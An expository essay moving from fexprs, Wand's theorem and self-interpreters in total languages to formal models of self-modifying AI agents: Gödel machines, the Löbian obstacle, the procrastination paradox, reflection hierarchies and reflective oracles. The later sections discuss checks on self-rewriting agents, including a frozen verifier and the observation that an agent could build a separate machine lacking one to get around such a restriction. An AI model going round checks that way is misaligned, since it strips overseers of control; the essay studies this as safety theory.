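Lisp programs are nested lists with the operator first, so `(+ 1 2)` adds 1 and 2, and `(f (+ 1 2))` calls `f` on the sum. If `f` is an ordinary procedure, it receives 3. If `f` is a fexpr, it receives the list `(+ 1 2)` and can count its items, evaluate it or ignore it. With fexprs, programmers can define constructs like `if`, which has to leave one of its branches unevaluated. Lisps of the 1960s and 70s had fexprs, but around 1980 the Lisp community replaced them with macros, which rewrite the source before the program starts. One problem with fexprs was that a compiler could not always tell in advance whether an operator was one.

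Suppose `$number?` is a fexpr that returns "true" if its operand is a number and otherwise loops forever. Then `($number? 3)` stops and `($number? (+ 1 2))` does not. So `(+ 1 2)` and `3` are not contextually equivalent, and constant folding is no longer a valid rewrite.

In a 1998 paper called *The Theory of Fexprs is Trivial*, Mitchell Wand proved that every other rewrite has the same problem. Wand's language, as Shutt restates it, has variables, functions and calls, plus `fexpr`, which turns a function into a fexpr, and `eval`, which turns data back into running code. Here λx.S is the function with parameter x and body S, V is a fully evaluated expression, and ⌈S⌉ is the expression S encoded as data. The language has three rules:

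- ((λx.S) V) becomes S with V in place of x.
- ((fexpr V) S) becomes (V ⌈S⌉).
- (eval ⌈S⌉) becomes S.

The encoding ⌈S⌉ is a function that takes five arguments, one for each kind of expression. It calls the argument that matches the kind of S and passes it the encoded parts of S. A program that receives ⌈S⌉ can therefore find out what kind of expression S is, then recursively do the same for its parts.

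Wand's theorem is that two expressions in this language are contextually equivalent only if they are identical up to the renaming of bound variables. The proof uses the same idea as `$number?`. If two expressions differ in more than names, comparing them from the top down reaches a position where, for example, one has a call and the other has a function. A fexpr can go to that position in its operand, stop if it finds a call, and loop if it finds a function. Renaming preserves equivalence because the encoding represents a variable by a variable, so the fexpr has no name to read.

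In a language with fexprs, which can read their arguments as code, no source rewrite that changes more than names is valid in every context. Even deleting code that never runs can change a result. But the theorem is only about rewrites that must be valid in every context, so a compiler that can see the whole program and finds no fexprs in it can still fold constants.

Wand's theory equates too few expressions to be useful, but treating equal expressions as interchangeable even where a program reads them as data would make all expressions equal. For example, `(* 0 17)` and `(* 0 42)` are both 0, so the two lists would be interchangeable as data. Their last items, 17 and 42, would then have to be interchangeable too. Shutt makes the same argument with a function that ignores its input, and derives that any two expressions are equal.

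### What the extra power costs

Wand credited Albert Meyer with an earlier observation that `quote`, which turns an expression into data, and `eval` together make contextual equivalence trivial. But DAY (2012), in the newsgroup post *Is contextual equivalence of a language with quote and eval, like Scheme*, quotes a published 1984 remark in which Meyer found the combination "safe enough" in Lisp, because `quote` acts only when Lisp reads the program in, and a program cannot pass it to a procedure.

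Shutt's *Explicit evaluation* (2013), a blog post, explains why quotation and fexprs affect optimization differently. Before the program starts, a preprocessor can replace `(quote (+ 1 2))` with instructions that build a list from the symbol `+` and the numbers 1 and 2, leaving no quoted expression for an optimizer to rewrite. A fexpr turns its operand into data while the program is running, which is too late for a preprocessor to make such a replacement.

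Felleisen's theory explains why adding a construct to a language can destroy equivalences. Some constructs are only abbreviations. For instance, `repeat s until e` is short for `s; while not e do s`. Felleisen calls a construct macro-expressible if a fixed template in the old language can replace every use of it. He proves that a construct is never macro-expressible if it makes two equivalent old expressions distinguishable. If it were, expanding every use of the construct in a program that distinguishes the two expressions would produce a program in the old language that still distinguishes them, which contradicts their equivalence.

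Fexprs therefore add something to the language that abbreviations could not provide, just as parallel-or does to PCF. Felleisen concludes that adding expressive power means losing intuitive equivalences. This is only a tendency, since Felleisen also shows that some constructs add power and preserve every old equivalence. Wand's theorem thus leaves open whether fexprs have to break so many equivalences.

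### Marking what to evaluate

Shutt responds that much of the problem comes from the notation. In Wand's language, as in most Lisps, an expression is evaluated unless its context prevents it, which Shutt calls implicit evaluation. The vau calculi, which Shutt designed as a replacement, use explicit evaluation, in which a list is data until a marker triggers its evaluation.

`[eval T e]` orders the evaluation of T in the environment e, a table that gives the meanings of names. `[combine F T e]` calls F on the operands T. Every procedure is at bottom a fexpr, and an ordinary procedure is a fexpr in a wrapper, `[wrap F]`, that evaluates the operands first. If `e0` is the standard environment, in which `+` means `[wrap add]`, the sum goes like this:

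```
[eval (+ 1 2) e0]
[combine [eval + e0] (1 2) e0]
[combine [wrap add] (1 2) e0]
[combine add ([eval 1 e0] [eval 2 e0]) e0]
[combine add (1 2) e0]
3
```

The operands get their own markers in the fourth line because `+` has a wrapper. In `[eval ($number? (+ 1 2)) e0]`, `$number?` has no wrapper, so no marker ever appears around `(+ 1 2)` and the fexpr receives the list unevaluated.

Once a term is marked for evaluation, no context can stop the evaluation and no fexpr can take the term apart. So `[eval (+ 1 2) e0]` is contextually equivalent to 3, and an optimizer can replace it with 3 anywhere. The bare list `(+ 1 2)` is still not equivalent to 3, nor should it be, since one is a list and the other a number.

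Shutt then writes Wand's relation in the same notation, next to the new one:

- New relation: for every context C, `C[eval T₁ e]` and `C[eval T₂ e]` give the same results.
- Wand's relation: for every context C, `[eval C[T₁] e0]` and `[eval C[T₂] e0]` are equivalent.

The two relations differ in where the context goes. In Wand's relation, the context is inside the marker, so it may contain a fexpr that reads T₁ before anything evaluates T₁. Shutt agrees that this relation is trivial for source expressions, in the vau calculi as in Wand's language. In the new relation, the context is outside the marker, so nothing in it can read T₁.

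The recovered equivalences are substantial. Shutt proves for a family of these calculi, including some with jumps and variables that change, that any two terms the rules equate are contextually equivalent. One part of the system has exactly the rules and equations of the λ-calculus, the standard theory of functions. Shutt also adds a single evaluation marker to Wand's own language, in which programs can read everything, and gets a theory where a marked expression is equivalent to its value.

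Both results are correct. Wand's covers source text that some program might still read, while Shutt's covers evaluations that nothing can now prevent. Shutt's result therefore lets a compiler use all the usual laws on an expression once it has established that the expression will be evaluated, for instance because nobody can redefine the operator as a fexpr. It doesn't help an optimizer that rewrites source without knowing where that source will end up.

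Establishing this takes work and sometimes fails. Fexpress, an experimental system for running fexprs in the language Racket, logs each time compiled code has to return to the interpreter to call a fexpr, so its developers can look for ways to avoid these returns.

Types can mark the same boundary. Kavvos's *Intensionality, Intensional Recursion, and the Gödel-Löb Axiom* divides a language into two regions. Programs can examine the code in one region but can use the contents of the other only as values, so the usual equalities between values still hold.

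### Interpreters in languages where every program stops

A program that reads code needs an interpreter to run it. Writing a language's interpreter in the language itself is easy for most languages but difficult for total languages, in which every program stops. Proof assistants such as Agda use total languages because they treat a program of a given type as a proof of the corresponding statement, and a program that loops forever could otherwise count as a proof of any statement.

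Ding and Zhang (2024), in *The Normalization Barrier Revisited*, review the classical argument that a total language has no self-interpreter. Suppose it had one, u, so that u(f̂, x) = f(x) for every program f, where f̂ is the text of f coded as a number. Let p(x) = u(x, x) + 1, which is also a program in the language. Running p on its own text gives

p(p̂) = u(p̂, p̂) + 1 = p(p̂) + 1

No number satisfies this. In an ordinary language, p simply runs forever on its own text, and there is no contradiction.

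Gross, Gallagher and Fallenstein (2016), in *Löb's theorem*, derive the same limit from logic. If programs of type X are proofs of X, then □X is the type of the source texts of such programs. An interpreter takes a text of type □X and returns a program of type X, so its type is □X → X, which is the reflection principle. Löb's theorem turns any program of that type into a program of type X. An interpreter that worked for every type would therefore yield a program of the empty type, and such a program is a proof of a contradiction.

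Gross and colleagues checked this argument in Agda for a small language. They also showed that one can safely add Löb's theorem to a language as a new construct when the meaning of each existing construct can be stated without going through the full list of the others. A total language can still contain an interpreter that runs a program for a given number of steps and reports whether it has finished, though the answer may be "not yet".

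*Breaking Through the Normalization Barrier* (Brown and Palsberg, 2016) therefore came as a surprise, because it presents a self-interpreter for System F-omega, a typed language in which every program stops. In this version, the text of a program has a type that depends on the program's type, and the interpreter turns that text back into the program. F-omega's type checker rejects the program p above because p uses x both as the text of a function and as that function's input, so the classical argument does not apply.

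This does not refute Löb's theorem. As Gross and colleagues explain, Brown and Palsberg's representation has no syntax of its own for types and uses the surrounding language's types instead. Stating Löb's theorem for such a representation requires an operator that solves every recursive definition, and that operator is inconsistent.

The result also depends on how one defines an interpreter. In *A Brown-Palsberg self-interpreter for Gödel's System T*, Andrej Bauer (2016) found that under Brown and Palsberg's definition, almost any total language with numbers and pairs has a self-interpreter, even a very weak one. Bauer calls this an abuse of the definition and asks for a better one. Part of the problem, as a commenter on the post pointed out, is that nothing inside the language guarantees that data of the right type came from a program.

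Ding and Zhang move type checking into the interpreter, where most real implementations do it. Every text, well typed or not, is now a number, and the interpreter returns either the code of the fully evaluated program or an error value. If F-omega contained both this interpreter and a function for joining two program texts, one could again write a program that runs its own text. That program would evaluate to a program containing its own code number written out in full. This is impossible under any ordinary numbering, because a program's code number is larger than any number written in it. So F-omega cannot contain both functions.

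In *Typed Self-Evaluation via Intensional Type Functions* (2017), Brown and Palsberg went on to study languages with typed self-evaluators, which return the text of a result rather than the program itself. Types can thus make self-interpretation safe, provided something outside the interpreter has already checked them.

### A gate that asks for proofs

In a reflective language, a program can change the interpreter that is running it, as well as read and run code. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) cites Wand's theorem as one reason people found such languages so hard to reason about. It proposes allowing these changes only when they come with a proof. The proposer may be a person, a search program or a language model, and nobody has to trust it, because a small checker, called the gate, examines the proof before the change takes effect.

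Amin's main example is a tower of interpreters. Level 0 is the user's program, level 1 is the interpreter that runs it, level 2 runs level 1, and so on. Level 1 stores the rule for handling calls as ordinary data, under the name `base-apply`, so a program can replace it. The gate between the levels requires each replacement to be a conservative extension, which means roughly that programs that already worked keep their results. A proof of this has to pass Lean's kernel, the small part of the Lean proof assistant that checks finished proofs.

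In Lisp, `(2 3 4)` is normally an error because 2 is not a procedure. One proposed change makes calling a number multiply it by its arguments, so `(2 3 4)` becomes 24. `(+ 1 2)` is still 3, and the change comes with a proof that it is a conservative extension, so the gate admits it. Another proposal is a wrapper that doubles every numeric result. It would turn `(+ 1 2)` into 6, so no such proof exists, and the gate rejects it. A faster `base-apply` with the same results would also satisfy the policy, but the gate would still reject it if nobody had found the proof.

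A language extension can preserve the results of old programs and still break equivalences between them. Wand's language is also a conservative extension of the λ-calculus, since programs without `fexpr` and `eval` run as before, but it loses every equivalence beyond renaming. Amin's accepted change loses a few. Before the change, `(2 3 4)` and `(5 6)` both fail, so an optimizer could replace either with an instruction to report an error. Afterwards they evaluate to 24 and 30, and a program optimized earlier would wrongly report an error. Amin lists as an open question which equational theories survive gated changes.

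The gate's policy can also change. It is data one level up, and a program can replace it if the gate at that level allows the change. Suppose someone proposes a looser policy at level 1 that would let the doubling wrapper pass. Whether the proposal is accepted depends on the policy at level 2, which someone may also have loosened. The guarantee for the user's program therefore depends on every policy above it, and ultimately on a trusted part that stays fixed, which in Amin's design is the proof checker.

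Amin leaves open how to reason about repeated changes of this kind, and which systems and gates can never work together. Löb's theorem rules out one natural approach, requiring a Lean proof that everything a new gate accepts satisfies the policy. If the new gate also relies on Lean proofs, Lean would have to prove the reflection principle for its own proofs about such changes, which it cannot do if it is consistent.

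## Models of agents that must approve their own successors

A program that acts in the world and can replace itself has the same problem as Amin's gate. Logicians and AI researchers call such programs agents and study the problem with simple mathematical models of them.

### Trusting a method without knowing the moves

Vingean reflection, named after the writer Vernor Vinge, is reasoning about a system whose exact outputs one cannot predict, especially a system much like oneself. Arbital's *Vingean reflection*, an entry on a reference site about AI alignment, illustrates this with Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue's programmers could not predict its moves, but they had good reason to run it because they knew how it searched through possible continuations and that the search aimed at winning.

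Like programmers building a system smarter than themselves, an agent that builds a more capable successor cannot predict in detail what the successor will do. *New report*, a 2015 announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains that an agent able to make such predictions would already be as smart as its successor. Even if the successor is only faster, working out all its actions in advance would use up the time it was meant to save. The models therefore let an agent prove general statements about all of its successor's actions, but not check the actions one at a time.

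General proofs of this kind are common in ordinary software. A programmer who installs a faster sorting algorithm can prove once that it sorts every list, without checking individual lists. The difficulty arises when the successor itself searches for a proof and acts on what it finds.

### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that may rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. Its initial software contains a problem solver that deals with the environment, a proof searcher, and axioms about the hardware, the rewards, whatever is known of the environment, and the initial software itself. A program can contain its own description for the same reason that quines exist. A utility function u measures the machine's expected performance from a given state.

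The searcher tries out programs that generate proofs. It is looking for a new piece of code, called switchprog, together with a proof of a "target theorem":

u(run switchprog now) > u(leave the software as it is)

When it finds such a pair, the machine runs switchprog, which may replace everything, including the searcher.

The right-hand side is the value of leaving the software alone. Because the machine would keep searching, that value already includes the value of any better switch it would find later. A proof of the target theorem therefore shows that switching now is better than waiting. Schmidhuber calls this the Global Optimality Theorem and proves it assuming that the axioms are consistent. That assumption is slightly too weak, since a consistent system can prove falsehoods, as PA plus "PA is inconsistent" does. The argument needs the target theorem to be true. Whichever assumption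 is used, a person outside the machine makes it.

Schmidhuber acknowledges that the machine must ignore any improvement whose value it cannot prove, and that in some environments it can prove none. He argues that this should not worry anyone, because people cannot do much without a proof either. This is a fair answer for rewrites that nobody can justify, but an outsider can justify some rewrites that the machine cannot.

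### A fallback, a suggester and a verifier

Fallenstein and Soares studied a simpler relative of the Gödel machine in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (2014). Their agent makes one observation o and takes one action a, each from a finite list. EU(o, a), a number between 0 and 1, is the expected utility of taking a after observing o. The agent needs a definition of this number that proofs can use, but it never has to calculate the number.

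The agent has three components:

- The fallback policy f gives a default action f(o) for each observation. It might always be "do nothing".
- The suggester is a clever program that nobody has to trust. It returns either an error or an action a with a proof, in some theory T, that EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, f(o)).
- The verifier checks the proof. If it is valid, the agent takes a, and otherwise it takes f(o).

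T could be ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory. Someone outside the agent can easily show that it never does worse than its fallback:

1. The agent takes either the fallback action or an action that came with a valid proof.
2. If it takes the fallback action, it does exactly as well as the fallback.
3. If it takes a suggested action, T proves that this action is at least as good.
4. Whatever T proves is true, so the action is at least as good.

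Now suppose that a is the action of installing a successor. The successor will make an observation o′ with probability P′(o′), follow a policy π′, and have expected utility EU′. Leaving out a term for the case where the agent breaks down before it can act again, Fallenstein and Soares assume that T proves

EU(o, a) = Σ P′(o′) · EU′(o′, π′(o′))

where the sum runs over all observations. This just says that installing the successor is worth whatever the successor goes on to achieve. They also assume that the new fallback policy f′ is no worse than the old one:

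Σ P′(o′) · EU′(o′, f′(o′)) ≥ EU(o, f(o))

To approve the successor, the agent then needs only one more fact, which is that the successor never does worse than its own fallback:

for every o′, EU′(o′, π′(o′)) ≥ EU′(o′, f′(o′))

If the successor has the same three components and uses a theory T′, this is the claim that the outsider has just proved about the original agent. The agent can repeat most of that proof. T can establish from the successor's source code that it will either take its fallback action or hold a T′-proof that its chosen action is at least as good. Write φ(o′, a′) for the inequality EU′(o′, a′) ≥ EU′(o′, f′(o′)). The last step, from "T′ proves it" to "it is true", requires T to prove

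for every o′ and a′, □φ(o′, a′) → φ(o′, a′)

where □ refers to proofs in T′. This is the reflection principle for T′. If T′ is the same theory as T, then by Löb's theorem T can prove it only if T already proves φ(o′, a′) for every observation and every action. That would mean that no action is ever worse than the fallback, so the new fallback policy would be the worst policy possible.

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this the Löbian obstacle. It blocks the general argument even when the successor is an exact copy or differs only in having a faster suggester. Anyone who trusts T can see that the rewrite is harmless, but an agent that must first prove this itself won't make the change.

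In a model this small, brute force would work. The agent could run the successor on every possible observation, collect the proofs the successor finds, and rely on them directly, as explicit reflection allows. But the agent would then have done all the successor's thinking in advance, which Vingean reflection assumes it cannot do.

Fallenstein and Soares treat the Gödel machine as an agent of this type whose fallback is to continue as a Gödel machine. It cannot justify switching to another Gödel machine that uses the same theory. It also has trouble justifying other switches, because the target theorem compares each switch with continuing unchanged. The machine cannot prove its theory consistent, so it cannot rule out that its unmodified self will one day derive a contradiction, use it to "prove" the target theorem for some switch, and by luck make the best switch possible. It therefore cannot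 show that a given change is better than no change. Paul Christiano raises a related puzzle in *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*: if an agent cannot trust its own reasoning, why should it believe that its continued existence is valuable?

In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the machine earns the maximum reward by repeatedly pressing a lever, and it proves that it should abandon a long set-up phase and start pressing. The obstacle doesn't arise here, because the new behaviour is fixed and no alternative could earn more. In another example, the machine doubles the speed of a subroutine in its proof searcher, which Schmidhuber suggests may be easy to justify whatever the exact utility. In ordinary software this would be one of the safest optimizations, since it produces the same results sooner. But a faster proof searcher is only worth having if the switches it finds are good,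 and a general proof of that seems to need the reflection principle again.

### The button that nobody presses

Giving the agent the missing principle as an axiom would make its theory inconsistent, by the earlier argument about such axioms. Fallenstein and Soares also give an example of what goes wrong that depends much less on the details of the logic.

In ordinary code, a routine can safely delegate its job to another routine that does the job correctly. Delaying work can even be an optimization. Many programs put off a calculation until something needs the result, and skip it if nothing ever does.

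Now take an agent whose only goal is that somebody presses a certain button, no matter when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, the same agent faces the same choice at the next step. Its fallback is to press. With the extra axiom, the agent can prove that doing nothing is at least as good:

1. At the next step, the agent will either press the button or do nothing.
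2. If it presses, the goal is achieved.
3. If it does nothing, it must have found a proof that doing nothing is as good as pressing, so that the button still gets pressed later.
4. By the axiom, what it has proved is true, so the goal is achieved in this case too.

The agent therefore does nothing. It faces the same situation at every later step, so it never presses the button. Yudkowsky called this the procrastination paradox.

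The agent's argument is like a function whose entire body is a call to itself. One can prove that if the inner call returns the right answer, so does the outer one, but the function never returns. To prove that a recursive function finishes, a programmer has to find a quantity that shrinks with every call and cannot shrink forever, and the agent's argument has no such quantity.

An agent that uses plain ZFC lacks the axiom and cannot complete step 4. It cannot justify doing nothing, so it falls back on pressing the button. Löb's theorem therefore prevents this endless delay, but it also prevents the agent from approving a harmless copy of itself. The two cases look the same to the agent, since in both it hands its task to an identical successor. A good repair has to let the agent approve the harmless copy without also letting it delay forever.

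Several agents also cannot avoid the problem by verifying one another in a circle. If T₀ proves that T₁ is consistent, T₁ proves the same of T₂, and so on until the last theory proves that T₀ is consistent, then T₀ can chain these proofs together and prove its own consistency. Łełyk and Walsh (2025) point out in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* that Gödel's theorem rules this out for any reasonable consistent theories. The theorem does not rule out an infinite sequence of theories in which each proves the consistency of the next.

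### Theories that count down

The simplest repair gives each successor a weaker theory. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ plus every axiom of the form "if Tₙ proves φ, then φ". An agent that uses T₇ can then approve a successor that uses T₆, because T₇ contains the reflection principle for T₆. That successor can approve one that uses T₅. After seven rewrites the agent uses T₀, and this argument does not justify another rewrite.

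The index gives the button argument the shrinking quantity it lacked. An agent that starts with T₇ can put off pressing the button at most seven times before the agent with T₀ has to press it.

Fallenstein and Soares find the countdown unsatisfying, but its drawbacks are smaller than they seem. The theories are all consistent if ZFC remains consistent with the added axiom that a "strongly inaccessible cardinal" exists, a kind of infinite size that ZFC cannot prove to exist. This one assumption covers every n, so starting at T₁₀₀₀₀₀₀ requires no stronger assumption than starting at T₇. The agent does lose the ability to prove some theorems with each rewrite. For example, T₇ can prove that T₆ is consistent, but T₆ cannot. However, few ordinary claims about programs depend on such theorems.

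In 2016 the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, had twelve anonymous reviewers assess three of MIRI's papers. One reviewer suggested this same solution of choosing a finite depth and adding enough reflection axioms to reach it. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) agreed that finite methods help "in a sense", but replied that MIRI was not planning to run agents like these and held back only by reluctance to pick a big number. Its researchers wanted to know why the best available models of abstract reasoning break down when applied to themselves. That is a good reason for a theorist to keep working on the problem, but the reply more or less concedes that an engineer who met the obstacle in this form could use a large number and move on.

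### Theories that count up

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also tried numbering the theories in the opposite order, so that T₀ proves the reflection principle for T₁, T₁ proves it for T₂, and so on, with the index increasing without limit. Each theory's definition refers to the next one. Stiennon's *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined* records a proof by Will Sawin, with contributions from Fallenstein, that exactly one sequence of theories fits the definition, despite the apparent circularity.

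The simple version of this idea fails. Łełyk and Walsh report that there is no computable list of consistent theories for which PA can prove, in a single theorem, that every theory on the list proves the next one consistent. A computable list can therefore work only if each theory proves the next one consistent but PA cannot prove that they all do.

In 2013, Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, described a neat way to do this. The theory Tₙ is PA plus one axiom:

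if n does not code a ZFC-proof of a contradiction, then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent

For any particular n, PA can decode the number and confirm that it does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, so Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. PA cannot prove this for all n at once, because that would amount to proving that ZFC is consistent.

Fallenstein argues that these theories are consistent if ZFC is. Suppose, within ZFC, that ZFC is inconsistent. Then some smallest n codes a contradiction, and the axiom of Tₙ is empty, so Tₙ is PA. Tₙ₋₁ is PA plus the statement that PA is consistent, Tₙ₋₂ adds one more layer, and so on down to T₀. ZFC can prove that all these theories are consistent. So ZFC proves "if ZFC is inconsistent, T₀ is consistent", which is equivalent to "if T₀ is inconsistent, ZFC is consistent". If T₀ were inconsistent, ZFC could verify the contradiction and so prove its own consistency,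 which by Gödel's theorem would make ZFC inconsistent. Therefore, if ZFC is consistent, so is T₀, and the consistency of the later theories follows from that of T₀.

Consistency is weaker than the reflection principle, but it is enough for some statements. Suppose φ has the form "every number k has property P", where a computation can check P for each k. If φ were false, Tₙ₊₁ could prove that some specific k is a counterexample. A consistent Tₙ₊₁ therefore proves φ only if φ is true, and Tₙ can carry out this argument. "The world is never destroyed" has this form, provided a computation can check whether the world is destroyed by any given time t.

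Fallenstein and Soares extend the result to an agent that maximizes total reward, as long as later rewards count for less and the weights add up to a finite total. The agent can then compare two infinite sums of rewards by comparing finite sums and bounding how much the remaining time could contribute. If the rewards and weights are computable, every comparison has the required form, and the agent can justify any number of rewrites.

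If "The button gets pressed at some time" is false, checking any single time cannot refute it, so even a consistent theory might prove it. Fallenstein's theories do not let an agent rely on a successor's proof of a statement like this. They are also sound, meaning that they prove only true statements. An agent that uses them and waits only when it has a proof that the button will be pressed therefore cannot wait forever, because it would then have proved something false.

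Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's own series uses a similar guard but includes the reflection principle for every formula. The series is consistent, but Fallenstein notes that it is unsound. Each agent in the series can prove that its successor will either press the button or have a correct proof that someone presses it later. Each agent therefore waits, and the button is never pressed, even though every theory in the series proves that it will be.

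A consistent theory can prove false statements about numbers because its axioms may describe other structures, called nonstandard models. These contain 0, 1, 2 and so on, followed by extra numbers that counting never reaches. In such a model, the button is pressed at a time given by one of these extra numbers, so it is never actually pressed.

In an unrestricted ascending series, each theory proves the reflection principle for the next, for all formulas. Every theory in such a series has only nonstandard models. This follows from a theorem by Fedor Pakhomov and Walsh, which Łełyk and Walsh cite, about 2-consistent theories. A theory is 2-consistent if all its theorems of the form "there is an x such that every y has property P" are true, where P is a property that a computation can check. No program can list an infinite sequence of 2-consistent theories, each of which proves that the next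 is 2-consistent. If one theory in the series were true of the ordinary numbers, every later theory would be too. They would then all be 2-consistent, which contradicts the theorem.

The same theorem fails one level down, for statements of the form "for every x there is a y with property P." Some computable sequences consist of theories whose theorems of that form are all true, and each theory proves this about the next. So an agent could in principle rely on a successor's proof that it will eventually answer every request. For the higher level, Łełyk and Walsh found sequences that arithmetic can define but no program can list, though whether such sequences exist depends on how they are written down. These would not help an agent, because it has to compute which theory to give its successor.

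Fallenstein's title calls the sequence descending, even though the index goes up, because each theory proves everything the next one does and a little more. The loss of strength is slight, since from some point on all the theories have the same proof-theoretic ordinal, a standard measure of strength, and none is weaker than PA. The more serious drawback is the restriction on which statements an agent can take on trust.

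### Letting the successor think but not act

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) changes what the agent may act on, rather than what it can prove, as the series of theories do. In Weaver's setting, a machine M may perform some action once it has verified a sentence A. To save time, M builds an assistant that searches for proofs in the same formal system. When the assistant reports that it has proved A, M knows □A but cannot infer A. M therefore has to fetch the proof and check it line by line, even though it already knows the proof will pass.

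The designers can fix this case by changing M's instructions so that □A permits any action that A permits. But this change doesn't cover everything M might prove. M might prove "for every n, □A(n)" when it needs "for every n, A(n)". It might also prove "A or □A" without being able to prove either A or □A alone.

To cover these cases, Weaver adds a predicate, "assertible", for sentences that have a perfect rational justification. From A, one may infer that A is assertible, but no axiom allows the reverse inference. The law of excluded middle does not apply to statements about assertibility. The resulting system can prove that each of its own theorems is assertible. Löb's theorem does not apply to this kind of soundness claim, because "assertible" does not imply "true" within the system. The designers then instruct M to treat "A is assertible" as permission for whatever A permits.

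This approach is only as safe as the arithmetic it starts from. Weaver proves that if that arithmetic is sound, the system never proves that a false arithmetical sentence is assertible. If the arithmetic is merely consistent, as with PA plus "PA is inconsistent", the system proves that 0 = 1 is assertible, and M would then treat anything that 0 = 1 permits as permitted.

A successor that can act is a harder problem, because M has to approve all of its future judgements in advance instead of one reported theorem at a time. Weaver suggests letting the successor search for proofs but not act on them. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean restricting which parts of its source code it may rewrite. M could then speed up its proof search freely, but could never improve the code that turns proofs into actions.

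Weaver also sketches a way to let the successors act, using constants κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, ..., each one larger than the next. The first agent may act if it can prove that its action makes the goal assertible κ₁ times over ("it is assertible that it is assertible that..."), the second needs κ₂ times, and so on. No ordinary numbers can satisfy all these conditions, since a countdown from any number ends. But any finite part of the list can be satisfied, so adding the whole list creates no contradiction. In effect this is the countdown from T₇, with an unspecified huge number instead of 7. Every agent can now approve the next. But the conditions are also met if each agent only activates its successor and none ever pursues the goal.

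### Whether the obstacle matters in practice

One reason to take the obstacle seriously is that a self-improving system might make many changes to itself. If each change independently has a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the system's goals, those goals survive a million changes only about 37% of the time. Fallenstein and Soares expect such a system to use some form of formal logic whenever it needs very high confidence in a property of its successor's code. The first version won't always be able to examine each successor's code in detail, because later versions may use designs it could not have understood. At some point it has to reason that its successor will build only safe successors because of how that successor checks them, and this reasoning needs the reflection principle.

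Several reviewers thought that real systems would not work this way. One expected agents to be "heuristic reasoners" that use logic where it helps but don't choose their actions by proving theorems. Another thought that reasoners that judge their own reliability from evidence, as people do, would probably not meet the obstacle. MIRI acknowledged in its announcement that real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs, and Soares agreed that people will most likely be unable to prove strong claims about the AI systems they build.

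Soares answered that a heuristic approximates something, and if that thing would not work, the heuristic probably won't work well either. This answer fits the button argument better than the Löbian obstacle. The button argument requires only that an agent trust its successor's conclusions enough, and Fallenstein showed that a system built on probabilities instead of proofs has nearly the same problem. The Löbian obstacle depends much more on the exact rules of formal proof. People rely on their future selves without proving themselves sound, which suggests that the obstacle can be avoided, though perhaps not with the confidence that a million rewrites would require.

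A different objection is that a system can improve a great deal while its top level stays fixed. Amin's design keeps its proof checker fixed, and Weaver's proposal fixes the code that acts. In Fallenstein and Soares's model, the designers could freeze the verifier and let the agent rewrite the suggester without any proof. The outside argument still applies because it doesn't depend on how the suggester works. All optimizations of the suggester are therefore safe, since a person has approved them all at once.

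When a reviewer proposed a similar modular scheme, Soares replied in the comments that MIRI had tried one and quickly found that it didn't help. He did not explain what went wrong, but the model suggests two difficulties. First, an agent that cannot edit its own verifier might still build a separate machine without one, so the restriction has to cover everything the agent does, not just changes to its own files. Fallenstein and Soares treat self-modification as an ordinary action for much the same reason. Second, the obstacle can arise even when the agent does not modify itself. Suppose it is considering buying a tool to use next week. To prove that the purchase is worthwhile, it has to prove that it will use the tool well, which is again a claim about decisions that it will base on proofs it has not yet found.

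Both difficulties are worse for an agent that makes long plans in an open-ended environment than for one that improves a compiler. A frozen checker and a long countdown would probably be enough for the compiler. The model doesn't show which of these agents future AI systems will resemble. It does show that no agent of this design can use the general argument to approve a successor with the same theory, however much computing power it has. The button example also shows that adding trust can be worse than the obstacle. But the model contains no estimate of how many useful rewrites a real system would miss. An agent that cannot prove a rewrite safe carries out its fallback, so the damage depends on how good a fallback its builders chose.

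## Models that replace proof with probability

Löb's theorem relies on condition D2, under which proofs of φ → ψ and φ combine into a proof of ψ. This condition fails if □φ means "φ has a probability above 90%". Both φ → ψ and φ can pass this test while ψ has a probability of barely more than 80%, so the derivation of Löb's theorem fails at its third line. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that the theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning.

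This removes an obstacle but doesn't yet give an agent any reason to trust its successor. Self-reference also causes problems that don't depend on Löb's theorem, because a program can look up a prediction of its own output and then do the opposite.

### An oracle that may toss a coin

A reflective oracle is an idealized device that answers questions about programs, including programs that query the same oracle. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, introduced the idea. A query consists of a program M, which may toss coins and consult the oracle, and a threshold p between 0 and 1. Roughly, the query asks whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than p. If M is certain to finish with output 0 or 1, the rules are:

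- If P(M = 1) > p, the oracle answers 1.
- If P(M = 1) < p, the oracle answers 0.
- If P(M = 1) = p, the oracle may give either answer, or choose at random with any probabilities it likes.

If M sometimes runs forever, the oracle's answers are less constrained. Suppose M outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.2, and otherwise never stops. The oracle must answer 1 for thresholds below 0.3 and 0 for thresholds above 0.8. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) places no constraint on its answers between those two values. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) requires a single cutoff in that range. The oracle must answer 1 below the cutoff and 0 above it, and may randomize only at the cutoff itself.

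Now let L be a program that queries the oracle about itself with threshold ½ and outputs the opposite of the answer. (L can contain its own text for the same reason that quines exist.)

- If the oracle always answers 1, L always outputs 0. Then P(L = 1) = 0, which is below ½, so the oracle should have answered 0.
- If the oracle always answers 0, L always outputs 1, and the oracle should have answered 1.
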